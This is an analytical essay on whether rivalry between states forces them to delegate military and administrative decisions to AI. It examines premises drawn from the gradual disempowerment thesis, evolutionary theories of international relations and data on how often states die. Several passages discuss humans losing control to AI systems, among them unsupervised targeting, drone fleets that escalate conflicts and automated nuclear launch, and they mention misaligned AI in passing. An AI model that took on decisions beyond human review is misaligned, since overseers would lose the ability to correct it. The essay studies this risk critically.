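# Does rivalry between states force them to delegate military and government decisions to AI?

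## The argument that rivalry forces states to hand control to AI

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that states will have to hand military and government decisions to AI systems, because states that keep people in charge will lose to states that don't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that countries that go on relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give AI more power.

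The claim is part of a larger thesis called gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work in many small steps, without any sudden takeover by a machine. States have looked after their citizens partly because they needed their labour and taxes, and a state that gets its revenue and defence from AI has much less reason to. Rivalry matters to the thesis because it answers the objection that a government aware of the danger can simply stop replacing people with AI, which perhaps it can't do if stopping means losing to a neighbour.

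*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. The defence analyst Paul Scharre is more careful. In a passage reproduced in *The Singularity Warfare* (2025), he writes that if large swarms of AI-directed drones succeeded in battle, other militaries might have to copy them to survive.

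Officials reason this way too. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered its forces to become "AI-first", arguing that "speed wins". It told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its users intend. In June the president told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). By December the Pentagon had deadlines for firming up a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officials who believe the argument may act on it even if it is unsound, so these decisions do not show that it is correct.

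### What counts as delegation

In this argument, delegating means letting an AI system's output settle, formally or in practice, what a human official or officer used to decide. Militaries often describe the degree of delegation by whether the human is inside, on or outside the "loop" of a decision, in the terms used by Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) in *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

In the weakest form of delegation, the AI advises and a person decides. In the 1990s, American commanders used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool to work out how to move personnel and supplies. Project Maven, begun by the Pentagon in 2017, uses image recognition to pick out possible targets in large amounts of battlefield data, and an analyst can then judge the results. A politician who asks a model which law to pass and how to word it also keeps the final decision.

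The AI may instead act while a person watches and can step in. In the US Air Force's "loyal wingman" concept, one operator directs several uncrewed aircraft, which share data and adapt to threats as they fly. In intelligence, Israel has used a system called Lavender to select targets. Reports that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on describe officers setting a threshold beyond which the system can mark a person for attack. In administration, the Pentagon announced a pilot in October 2026 that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is supervised delegation as long as officials actually review the markings.

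When the AI acts alone, nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical military case in which governments write their "red lines" directly into drone fleets, which then escalate a conflict by following those rules. Similarly, an intelligence agency's software could choose whom to watch without an analyst reading the list, or a benefits office's system could refuse claims without an official ever opening the files.

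There is no sharp line between supervised and unsupervised decisions. Officers who set Lavender's threshold once and then approve whatever it returns are supervising in name only. Critics made a similar complaint at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Even advice becomes delegation once the official receiving it stops weighing it. So a state can reach the strongest degree of delegation without anyone choosing it, and a rule that "a human decides" may hide how much has been delegated.

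### Anarchy and relative power

The argument borrows two ideas from the study of international relations. The first is anarchy, which in that field means the absence of any authority above states rather than disorder. A country under attack has no police to call, and nobody can reliably compel a strong state to keep a treaty, so a country's safety depends on its own forces and whatever help its friends choose to give. The second idea is that what counts under anarchy is relative power, a state's strength compared with that of its rivals. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory of state behaviour on these ideas.

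An invented example shows why relative power worries people. Two countries start with 100 units of strength each. One keeps people in charge and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other delegates to AI and grows by 4 per cent. After twenty years the first has about 149 units and the second about 219. The first country is about 50 per cent stronger than when it started, but it has only about two-thirds of its rival's strength. After three years, however, it still has 94 per cent of its rival's strength, so a real relative loss can take longer to matter than most governments stay in office.

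It also follows that a cautious country loses no ground to an equally cautious rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes a similar proposal for a different reason. Each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, because fully autonomous forces could be more dangerous to everyone than forces commanded by enemy officers.

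### The five premises

Kulveit and colleagues don't set their argument out in steps. To reach the conclusion that states have no choice, it needs something like the following:

1. Delegation gives a state an advantage over its rivals.
2. States that fall behind disappear, shrink or copy the leaders.
3. This happens fast enough to shape choices about AI.
4. No substitute, such as nuclear weapons, allies or geography, protects a state that declines.
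5. Domestic institutions cannot sustain a refusal.

Therefore states must delegate, whatever their people or leaders prefer.

The opening premise is about delegating decisions to AI, which is narrower than using AI. Mishra and colleagues call the integration of AI into the military domain inevitable, and they may well be right, but an army can use AI widely and still leave the decisions to its officers. For the premise to hold, removing the person from the decision must itself give a state an advantage. It plausibly could in a fight between drone swarms, where seconds count, but it is much less clear what a state gains from saving a few seconds when deciding whether to start a war. The AI must also decide well, because a state gains nothing by quickly starting fights it cannot win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites experiments from 2024 in which language models, placed in military planning scenarios,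 tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, often without a clear strategic reason. Models have improved so much since then that this result should carry little weight now.

Premise 2 combines two very different outcomes. A state can disappear, and its practices disappear with it. If a state instead copies its rival, every state survives, and someone in the copying government has chosen to copy, perhaps mistakenly. Both outcomes count as selection pressure, which is the degree to which a practice spreads because states with it survive, grow or attract imitators more than states without it. But the word "forces" fits the first outcome much better than the second.

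Much of the intuition behind this premise seems to come from markets, where a firm that can't match its rivals' costs loses customers, runs out of money and closes. Economists call this exit. A failing state can raise taxes, print money or default on its debts and carry on, and most of its people can't leave. Argentina, for example, has defaulted repeatedly and survived. No court can liquidate a state, so it exits only if another state conquers, occupies or absorbs it, which is expensive and may go badly for the conqueror. There are also only about two hundred states, compared with millions of firms, and only a handful of them lead in AI. Competition among very many firms can weed out a bad practice even when luck decides many individual cases, but luck matters much more when there are so few competitors.

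The argument also depends on how soon the penalty for falling behind arrives. A penalty that arrives after forty years will have little effect on a government choosing an AI policy this year. Defenders of the argument have two reasonable replies. The first is that an advantage in AI might compound faster than older industrial advantages did, so that the gap in the example above opens in three years instead of twenty. The second is that officials can act on a penalty they only expect, as the Department of War's memorandum shows. But the second reply changes the argument, because it makes fear of losing the cause of delegation, and that fear can be mistaken.

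Whether the premise about substitutes holds depends on a country's circumstances. A state that can destroy an invader's cities may not need to match the invader's drones to avoid conquest, and a state with strong allies or an ocean around it may be able to fall somewhat behind safely. A state might also threaten to sabotage a rival's AI programme. Such protection may not extend to trade or influence, so a protected state could still decline. States may also delegate decisions about these defences to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that automated nuclear decisions would appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

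Premise 5 has drawn the most direct criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account each change reinforces the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can still decide whether to walk through. The objection is fair against a forecast but weaker against the argument from rivalry, because its supporters can accept that some countries will resist and reply that those countries will lose. Whether that reply works depends on the earlier premises. Opposition at home has little time to prevail if the penalty for refusing is severe and quick, but voters, legislatures and officers can keep up a refusal for decades if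 the penalty is mild.

Leaders also have their own reasons to refuse to hand over control. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost their own power. Davidson would weigh the actual strength of the pressure to "compete viciously" against their interest in staying in control. Few people would need to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Davidson grants that this argument is much weaker if the AI systems are misaligned. Davidson also doesn't assume that handing over decisions is bad, since a well-aligned system might govern better than people do, but that is a separate question from whether states could decline to do so.

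Davidson compares the leaders' situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Here to cooperate is to hold back from delegating. Let T be the payoff to a side that defects while the other cooperates, R the payoff to each when both cooperate, and P the payoff to each when both defect, with T greater than R and R greater than P. If each side answers one defection by defecting ever after, cooperation can last provided that

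δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where δ is the weight a side puts on the next round compared with this one. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, δ must be at least one half. But δ also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a short lead in AI let one state settle the contest for good, its rival would have no later round in which to punish it, and the cooperative solution could collapse. Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy. That seems right if leads are temporary and each side can see what the other is doing, and much too hopeful if they aren't.

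### The strong claim and the weak one

The argument concludes that if a state's rivals delegate decisions to AI, the state will have to do so too, whatever its people want. This is a strong claim, because it requires that a state whose rivals delegate is almost certain to follow, however much its leaders and citizens object. A weaker claim is that rivalry makes delegation more likely or brings it sooner. This requires only that a state is more likely to delegate when its rivals do than when they don't.

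The strong claim needs much more support than the weak one because all five of its premises have to hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole set about 33 per cent. The weak claim requires only that delegation brings some advantage, real or perceived, and that officials worry about their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues write that such countries "may" lose ground, which is closer to the weak claim than many retellings are.

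There is decent historical evidence for the weak claim that rivalry makes states adopt technology faster. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* examines how states adopted technology over two hundred years. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and government policies to promote technology were associated with worries about growing competition abroad. We would expect this pattern if leaders feared attack or coercion. However, a state can adopt a technology quickly without letting it make decisions. The finding also implies that the pressure varies from one period to another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states never have a choice.

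States also have reasons to delegate that don't depend on rivalry. Kulveit and colleagues list two: AI may make administration more efficient, and it may give a government tighter control over its own population. A government with no foreign enemies would still want to collect taxes at lower cost, and an insecure ruler might still want automated surveillance. But the same ruler may not trust a machine with the army, so the wish for control can also work against delegation.

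Given these motives, even if many states hand decisions to AI over the next few years, that will not show that rivalry made them do it. Lawrence reported that officials in the Pentagon's classification pilot complained of "dysfunction" in outdated procedures, as officials in any large office might, but also called those procedures "endangering" to the department's mission. War can also lead a state to delegate by wearing it down. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how fragile states in long conflicts might use AI to fill administrative and intelligence posts that people used to hold. Such a state would be replacing staff it had lost, and it might do so even if its enemy had no AI. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require comparing states that face dangerous rivals with states that don't, or comparing tasks that could affect the outcome of a war with tasks that matter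 only at home.

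## What selection means when the competitors are states

The premise that states which fall behind will disappear, shrink or copy the leaders is a claim about selection. Selection requires that states differ in some practice, such as how much they delegate to AI, and that the difference affects how well they do. States also have to keep the practice long enough for the effect to build up, a condition known as retention. If each new government reverses the last one's policy on delegation, nobody can attribute a country's rise over twenty years to that practice.

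Genes provide retention in animals. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, proposes that in states it comes from lasting material resources, institutions and "strategic culture", a country's settled beliefs and preferences about dealing with other countries. A particular AI model would be a poor source of retention, because a newer one soon replaces it. The habit of relying on models could last much longer, especially in a ministry that has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

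### An idea borrowed from economics

Kenneth Waltz built his theory of international relations on selection in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but economists had worked out the logic almost thirty years earlier. Their textbooks assumed that firms maximise profits, despite growing evidence that managers didn't make the necessary calculations and couldn't have. Alchian (1950) replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that they don't need to, because firms that make some profit survive and firms that make losses close, whatever their managers were thinking. A firm only has to be good relative to its competitors, since "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

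Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might admire their drivers' foresight. If the petrol supply moves to another road, a different set of drivers will look wise, though none of them has changed course. Stephen Enke made the same point in 1951, in a passage that Rendall quotes, by observing that the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than the ones dying outside.

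Luck is therefore easy to mistake for skill. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the score is level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's long life is weak evidence of skill until we know how many firms started out. The same is true of a great power that has lasted two centuries, because many states that might have become great powers never did.

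*Theory of International Politics* doesn't cite Alchian or Enke, though Rendall finds their influence on it unmistakable. The idea also came partly from military planning before Waltz applied it to states. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

Waltz described two ways successful practices spread among states. The first is competition, in which states that do badly lose power or disappear, and their practices go with them. The second is socialization, in which states become alike because they imitate the successful, absorb shared norms and want others to accept them as competent. Socialization includes emulation, the deliberate copying of another state's military or administrative practices, which Waltz expected even of revolutionary governments that despised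 the states they copied. Under competition alone, AI delegation would spread because states that kept human officers declined, even if no government learned from their example. Generals who saw a rival's drones win a battle and ordered similar ones would be spreading it by emulation.

Waltz's theory predicts which practices will become common, not what a given state will do. Alchian insisted on the same limit for firms, and in a later comment that Rendall quotes, he warned that it is "fatal" to treat selection as a theory of individual behaviour. This limit is a difficulty for the argument about AI, which concludes that each state must delegate. Selection by competition can support a conclusion about the mix of states that eventually results, but any one government can still make a mistake, or make a choice and suffer the consequences.

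In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that Waltz gave up too much by not assuming that states are rational. Without a separate theory of domestic politics, he says, Waltz's theory cannot explain what states do. He expects it to explain outcomes poorly too, which Waltz considered its strength, because outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do. Waltz expected coalitions to form against aggressors, but the great powers failed to balance effectively against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, and the coalition against Nazi Germany came together only after Hitler had overrun much of Europe. Mearsheimer adds that if some states are reckless, sensible ones have good reason to arm and take risks as well, making the world more dangerous than Waltz describes. He concludes that the theory works best as advice about how states should behave.

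The objection about outcomes carries over to AI. A state that falls behind suffers only if a rival notices its weakness, decides to exploit it and does so competently. Governments that often misjudge the balance of power will often miss the chance. Waltz can correctly reply that selection doesn't need clever competitors, but it still needs a good number of failures.

### Whether the competition is fierce enough

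Even in markets, economists questioned how many competitors fail. Edith Penrose objected in 1952, in an article that Rendall quotes, that nothing about how firms are founded ensures that more start up than can survive. If there is room for most of them, second-rate firms will last. *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?* (Levallois 2011) finds that Penrose also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias, as in social Darwinism. Her suspicion is a good reason to be wary of any argument that a practice is necessary for survival, since such an argument also excuses the people who adopt it, though it doesn't show how fierce competition is.

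Penrose's objection is stronger for states, which disappear far less often than firms. When they do disappear, the cause may have little to do with how well they governed themselves. The scholar John Setear, also quoted by Rendall, asks whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway that only the latter two deserved to fall to Germany. Geography seems a better explanation. Someone who compared the four countries' armies or ministries in 1945 to learn what had kept two of them free could easily have drawn the wrong lesson.

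Alexander Wendt argues that shared ideas shape international politics as much as weapons do. His *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) distinguishes two processes that are often both called "selection." The first is natural selection, in which units that fail to survive and reproduce are replaced, without anyone having to think about it or intend it. Wendt accepts that this may have mattered a great deal in the distant past. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC. It has about 200 now, and the units that were bad at power politics presumably disappeared more often.

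Wendt thinks modern states survive too easily for natural selection to have much effect on them. Weak states live alongside strong ones, and Germany and Japan recovered from total defeat. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a global coalition reversed the conquest. Realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer might answer that states are simply hard to kill. Wendt agrees in part but says this doesn't explain why strong states leave weak ones alone, or why states died more often in earlier periods. Wendt's explanation is sovereignty, the practice by which states recognise one another's right to exist and limit their aggression accordingly. If so, the low death rate is less secure than it looks, because states could stop observing the practice.

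Cultural selection, in Wendt's account, works through imitation and learning, and can change a whole population of states within a generation without any state dying. It works only through officials' beliefs, which make no difference to natural selection. It also depends on what people count as success, which varies. Conquest once brought a state glory and now tends to make it a pariah. If governments came to regard autonomous forces as the mark of a serious military, some would buy them for prestige, even where they were of little use.

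Waltz had an answer to the objection that states rarely die. In 1986 he compared great powers to the giant firms in a market with few competitors, which seldom go bankrupt although their fortunes rise and fall. On this view, selection can affect which states are most powerful even if all of them survive. Rendall calls this a good reply but points out that it changes the meaning of fitness from a tendency to survive to a tendency to reach the top and stay there.

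### Surviving and remaining a great power

Rendall rebuilds the theory on the new meaning of selection. Survival is easy enough that states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it, but remaining a great power is hard. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition after the seventeenth century and had about three hundred fairly quiet years. Prussia stayed in, became Germany, tried twice to dominate Europe and was partitioned. Sweden is the better model for security, but a state that wanted influence would have to follow Prussia's example.

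Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. Influence differs from power because a state may leave its power unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars. If fitness simply meant having influence, it would be circular to say that the fittest states have the most. Expected influence avoids this because it is a propensity, which luck can override. A fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one. But measuring a propensity requires many cases, and there have been few great powers, so Rendall relies mostly on historical illustrations.

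A state's influence also includes the spread of its practices. A state can produce new states, for example by founding colonies, but these rarely become great powers, and the United States is the only clear exception. More often, existing states copy it. Revolutionary France showed how nationalism could raise mass armies, and Germany learned from it.

The result is a theory in which great powers behave as if they were trying to maximise their influence, whatever they believe they are doing. Rendall compares them to gamblers at the top table in a casino. We can predict that they will bet heavily without knowing why they came, because people who won't bet heavily don't get to play there. If delegation to AI brings influence, we should expect to find it sooner or later among the leading states. But this pressure falls mainly on states that are great powers or want to be. When a government in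 Washington or Beijing says it has no choice, it may mean that it has no choice if it wants to keep its rank. That is a strong motive, but it is different from a threat to survival. Most governments don't have such a rank to lose, though some of their countries border a great power.

Rendall adds a second level of selection, inside the state. A practice can help a country against its rivals but hurt the people within the country who promote it. After Napoleon, European monarchs knew that nationalism made armies stronger, but they kept nationalists out of power because nationalism also threatened their dynasties. Nationalism benefited both states and their rulers only once governments had learned to turn it to their own use, by the late nineteenth century. In democracies today, selection at the two levels often favors different policies. Voters mostly want security, so politicians who avoid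 risky wars tend to do well, even when a war would have increased the country's influence.

Rendall compares democracies to worker-managed firms to explain why more aggressive dictatorships haven't pushed them aside. Such firms put jobs and safety ahead of some profit, yet many last for decades, contrary to the simple theory, probably because their workers are more productive. Similarly, the Soviet Union competed harder than the Western democracies during the Cold War but had a smaller economy. A country that kept human officials in charge might also offset the disadvantage if it had other strengths.

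Whether selection between states outweighs selection within them depends on how harshly states compete. Rendall cites work on firms suggesting that the survivors have committed, hard-working staff where companies often fail, while people look after their own interests where failure is rare. If that holds for states, it supports the earlier point that resistance at home can last where the penalty for falling behind is mild.

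### How fast a practice could spread

A small model shows how strong selection would have to be. Let p be the share of states that have a practice, and suppose it changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p),

where s is the practice's advantage per year. Spread is slow at first, when few states have the practice, fastest when half have it, and slow again when few states remain to change. At 10 per cent the odds of having the practice are 1 to 9 and at 90 per cent they are 9 to 1, so the odds must grow 81-fold. That takes ln(81)/s years, or about 4.39/s. With s at 0.1 it takes 44 years. For the practice to go from 10 to 90 per cent in a decade, s must be about 0.44.

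The advantage has three sources:

s = s_exit + s_growth + s_copy.

Here s_exit is the difference in yearly death rates between states without the practice and states with it, s_growth is the difference in their growth rates, and s_copy measures how readily states adopt the practice from others. Growth doesn't change a count of states, so to include it we have to weight each state by its power and treat p as a share of world power. Waltz and Rendall would both accept this weighting, since they are interested in the states that matter most.

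The disappearance of states that do not delegate could hardly, on its own, raise the share that do from 10 to 90 per cent in ten years. In a world of 200 states, 20 of which delegate, about 178 of the others would have to disappear. By comparison, the number of political units fell from 600,000 to 200 over three thousand years, or about 0.27 per cent a year. If states that do not delegate disappeared at that rate and no others did, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent would take over 1,600 years. That rate is a net average, and states have tended to disappear in waves around great wars, so the share could rise much faster in one terrible decade, but that decade would have to be far worse than the 1940s for the share to reach 90 per cent.

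The two countries in the earlier example, growing at 2 and 4 per cent a year, give an s_growth of about 0.02, so the shift would take 220 years. For it to happen in a decade, delegating states would have to outgrow the rest by roughly 44 percentage points every year. Conquest could help if the winners kept the losers' people and industry. Someone who expects AI to automate most research and production might not rule out such a gap, but most of that growth would come from using AI in laboratories and factories. The argument works only if handing over command or administration would itself produce a large part of the extra growth.

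Copying could produce the same rise under much less extreme conditions. If s_copy is 0.44, a state that doesn't delegate has about a 4 per cent chance of starting in a given year when a tenth of states already do, and about a 20 per cent chance when half do. If states copied one leader, such as the United States, rather than responding to the number of adopters, a steady chance of about 20 per cent a year would produce the same rise in a decade. That is fast for a government, but conceivable for something it can buy as software. So if delegation does spread through the world's states within ten years, most of that spread will almost certainly be due to copying.

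But states may copy for poor reasons. Alchian noticed that firms copy whatever visible successes have in common, partly because copying lets managers avoid a real decision. Following the usual rule also gives managers an excuse if they fail, whereas departing from it would make them look reckless. Defence ministers surely have the same incentive. A high s_copy could therefore reflect a real military advantage or many officials protecting themselves, and we can't tell which from the speed of the spread.

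The model is crude. It keeps s constant and treats states as numerous and alike. It also can't explain how a practice begins, since p stays at 0 if it starts there, so some state has to delegate first for its own reasons. Alchian made the general point that how common a practice becomes depends on both how well it does and how likely anyone is to try it.

### A state that delegates, rises and collapses

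Suppose a state hands its military planning to AI and gains influence for twenty years. Then the state collapses because the AI makes a ruinous decision that nobody left in the ministry can correct. It is hard to say whether delegation made this state fitter.

For Rendall, whether a practice increases a state's influence depends on the period considered. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s but later led them into encirclement and defeat, so it raised their expected influence in the short run and lowered it in the long run. A practice can also spread while the state that first benefited from it declines. French nationalism helped Napoleon conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it and then eclipsed France. Delegation to AI could spread in the same way, even if it eventually ruins the states that adopt it.

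Whether selection would eliminate such a practice depends on how fast it spreads. With s at 0.44, delegation goes from two states in two hundred to 180 in about fifteen years, so nearly every state would have adopted it before the first collapse, and few governments would still know how to manage without it. If it spread only through a growth advantage of 0.02, the early adopters would collapse while delegation was still rare, and the other states could learn from them. The argument about AI requires fast copying, which would not give states time to find out whether delegation is safe. Whether delegation spread quickly or slowly, a government that refused it would have to survive twenty years of relative weakness before benefiting from its caution, and its chances depend on how often stronger states actually destroy weaker ones.

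## How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often and why states disappear. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) counts a state as dead once it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This includes conquest, long occupation and peaceful merger, but not coups or defeats in which a state loses only some of its territory.

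According to Knowt's study notes, *State Death in the International System*, the article lists 50 deaths among the 202 states that existed at some point after 1816, and 35 of those deaths were violent. Fazal's later book, *State Death* (2008), finds that half the countries on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The article's proportion is lower, at about a quarter, but its 202 states include the many countries that became independent after 1945, when state deaths had become rare.

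Fazal (2022) calculates in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Fazal identifies only four clear cases of state death since 1945: North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, and the United States occupied Afghanistan and then Iraq after 2001.

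### Which states died

Fazal used event-history analysis, a method that medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. It estimates a state's hazard, which is its chance of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h₀(t) is a baseline risk, each x is a characteristic of the state, such as having an ally, and exp(β) is the number by which that characteristic multiplies the risk.

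Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, died most often. According to the Knowt notes, their risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. Fazal argues that each rival fears the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, which divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795 despite its internal reforms and alliances.

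After 1945, a state's risk of violent death fell to about 6 per cent of its earlier level. Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Neither national capabilities nor alliances made a clear difference to the risk of violent death. Among buffer states, more powerful ones were slightly less likely to die overall, but no less likely to die violently.

The weak link between power and survival matters most for the argument about AI, because that argument assumes that strength keeps states alive. If strong and weak states die at nearly the same rate, even a large military advantage from AI commanders would hardly change which states are left after fifty years. Location did affect survival, but adopting AI doesn't change where a state is.

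A país facing a particular enemy may still need a good deal of power to survive, even though Fazal found that power was a poor predictor of survival across all states. Her index measures a state's share of the world's capabilities, not its strength against the neighbour most likely to invade. Threatened countries also tend to arm and look for allies, which can hide whatever protection the arms and allies provide.

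### The dispute over early modern Europe

Perhaps 1816 is too late to start counting state deaths. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war had already largely determined which European states would survive by then. As fighting became more expensive, larger states could better afford it, and they absorbed the smaller ones. Tilly estimated that Europe had 200 political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

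Scott Abramson checked this with maps of European states from 1100 to 1790 and found nearly the opposite. His data show 263 states in 1490 and still 215 in 1790. The typical state became smaller, and larger states were more likely to die. Abramson explained this pattern more by fertile soil and growing towns than by war.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, matched Abramson's borders to a list of 346 wars between states, so that they could tell land won in war from land gained peacefully. They also replaced the count of states, in which a tiny bishopric weighs as much as France, with a measure of concentration,

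C = Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is state i's share of all the territory. C is the probability that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. Equal-sized states would give those values if Europe had had about eleven of them at the start and a little over four at the end.

War accounted for much of this. Prussia grew mainly by conquest, as did Russia from the mid-sixteenth century, although France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting. States that had already won land in war tended to win more. Cederman and colleagues mostly resolved the puzzle of the dying large states by separating war from peace. Small states died far more often than large ones in wartime, but less often in peacetime. Many states of the period ended in dynastic unions, when one ruler inherited another's lands.

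Even so, Cederman and colleagues find little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest and absorption. Their evidence fits selection through growth better than selection through death, since states that succeeded in war grew while many small states survived. That gives the argument about AI some support. But the growth took three centuries, and it later reversed. Concentration peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, which made Europe as fragmented as it had been in the early seventeenth century.

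### Small seizures and a wider definition of death

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found, using new data on attempts to take territory, that attempts to conquer whole states faded after 1945 while attempts to take parts of states remained common. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Challengers now more often use a fait accompli, quickly seizing a small place and leaving the other side to accept the loss or start a war over it. They increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison.

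Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, or one to two a year, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026). Many of these attempts had little to do with the land itself. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that military officers often seize small disputed areas to win promotion or political office, especially where the armed forces have a lot of political power.

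This makes the usual penalty for weakness much smaller than proponents of the argument about AI suppose. A country that neglected its forces might lose an empty island, perhaps only because a foreign officer wanted a promotion. The loss would be humiliating and could end a minister's career, but the country's way of running its army and ministries would survive. Altman also finds that miscalculated seizures have set off many of the wars since 1945, so even a small seizure can become very dangerous.

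Douglas Lemke's *How States Die* widens the count in another way, by including "territorial contenders", groups that control land and people without diplomatic recognition, as Somaliland does. Lemke also treats a state as dead when such a contender replaces its government, and counts Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a death although nobody conquered it. In a review of the book, Gleditsch calls this definition unconventional and asks whether other kinds of regime change should also count.

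Lemke's definition has some merit for a question about practices. A new government can immediately abandon the old one's methods even if the borders don't change, while a conquered state may get its old rulers back within months, as Kuwait did. In Lemke's data, which go back to 1810, defeat in conflict raises the risk of state death. This supports one part of the argument from rivalry, since some states could die if keeping humans in command makes them lose wars. Yet Gleditsch thinks the findings as a whole fit realism less well than they fit a world in which shared rules govern how states treat one another.

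### Why conquering whole states became rare

Fazal gives much of the credit to the territorial integrity norm, the rule that states may not take one another's land by force. Woodrow Wilson championed it, within limits, after the First World War, and the United States helped write it into the United Nations Charter after the Second. The best evidence for the norm is that several later invaders were strong enough to take land but only replaced the government. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia after 1978. The United States toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders unchanged.

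Altman doubts that the norm made conquest rare. A rule against taking land should have reduced small seizures along with large ones, but seizures of sparsely populated, undefended places haven't declined. On this view, states avoid aggression likely to start a war, and conquest became rare because war did. The timing also casts doubt on the norm's effect. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that European international law already placed meaningful limits on conquest in the nineteenth century, when states were dying regularly, so a rule alone is evidently not enough to prevent conquest.

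American power may explain why the ban on annexation has lasted when the earlier rule did not. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* attributes the ban's survival to United States security commitments, and Americans led the coalition that freed Kuwait. Nuclear weapons gave the great powers another reason to avoid war with one another, but they don't explain as well why weak states without them have survived next to stronger neighbours.

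Conquest may also bring fewer benefits than it used to, because trade lets a country obtain its neighbour's oil or grain without governing the neighbour. Fazal's history of colonialism suggests that trade alone gives states only weak protection. African and Asian states that had signed commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Formal recognition seems to have protected states better than commerce did.

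These explanations are compatible, and the data can't separate them cleanly because most of the causes arrived together around 1945. Fear of a large war is probably the best explanation for why states stopped trying to absorb their neighbours, and the norm helps to explain why they installed governments instead of annexing countries. It matters which causes were important, because AI could affect some and not others. If automated factories could run without a willing local workforce, for example, seizing them might become more profitable.

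### Whether conquest is returning

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt in over thirty years to conquer an internationally recognised country outright. Fazal argues in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that the norm against conquest is eroding, though mostly through smaller seizures. Fazal expects attempts as large as Russia's to stay rare for now and worries more about small seizures that provoke little response. Foreign governments protested when Russia took Crimea in 2014 but did not reverse the seizure, and they hardly reacted when Azerbaijan took over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. The countries in most danger would again be buffer states, including former Soviet republics between Russia and NATO, and Nepal and Bhutan between China and India.

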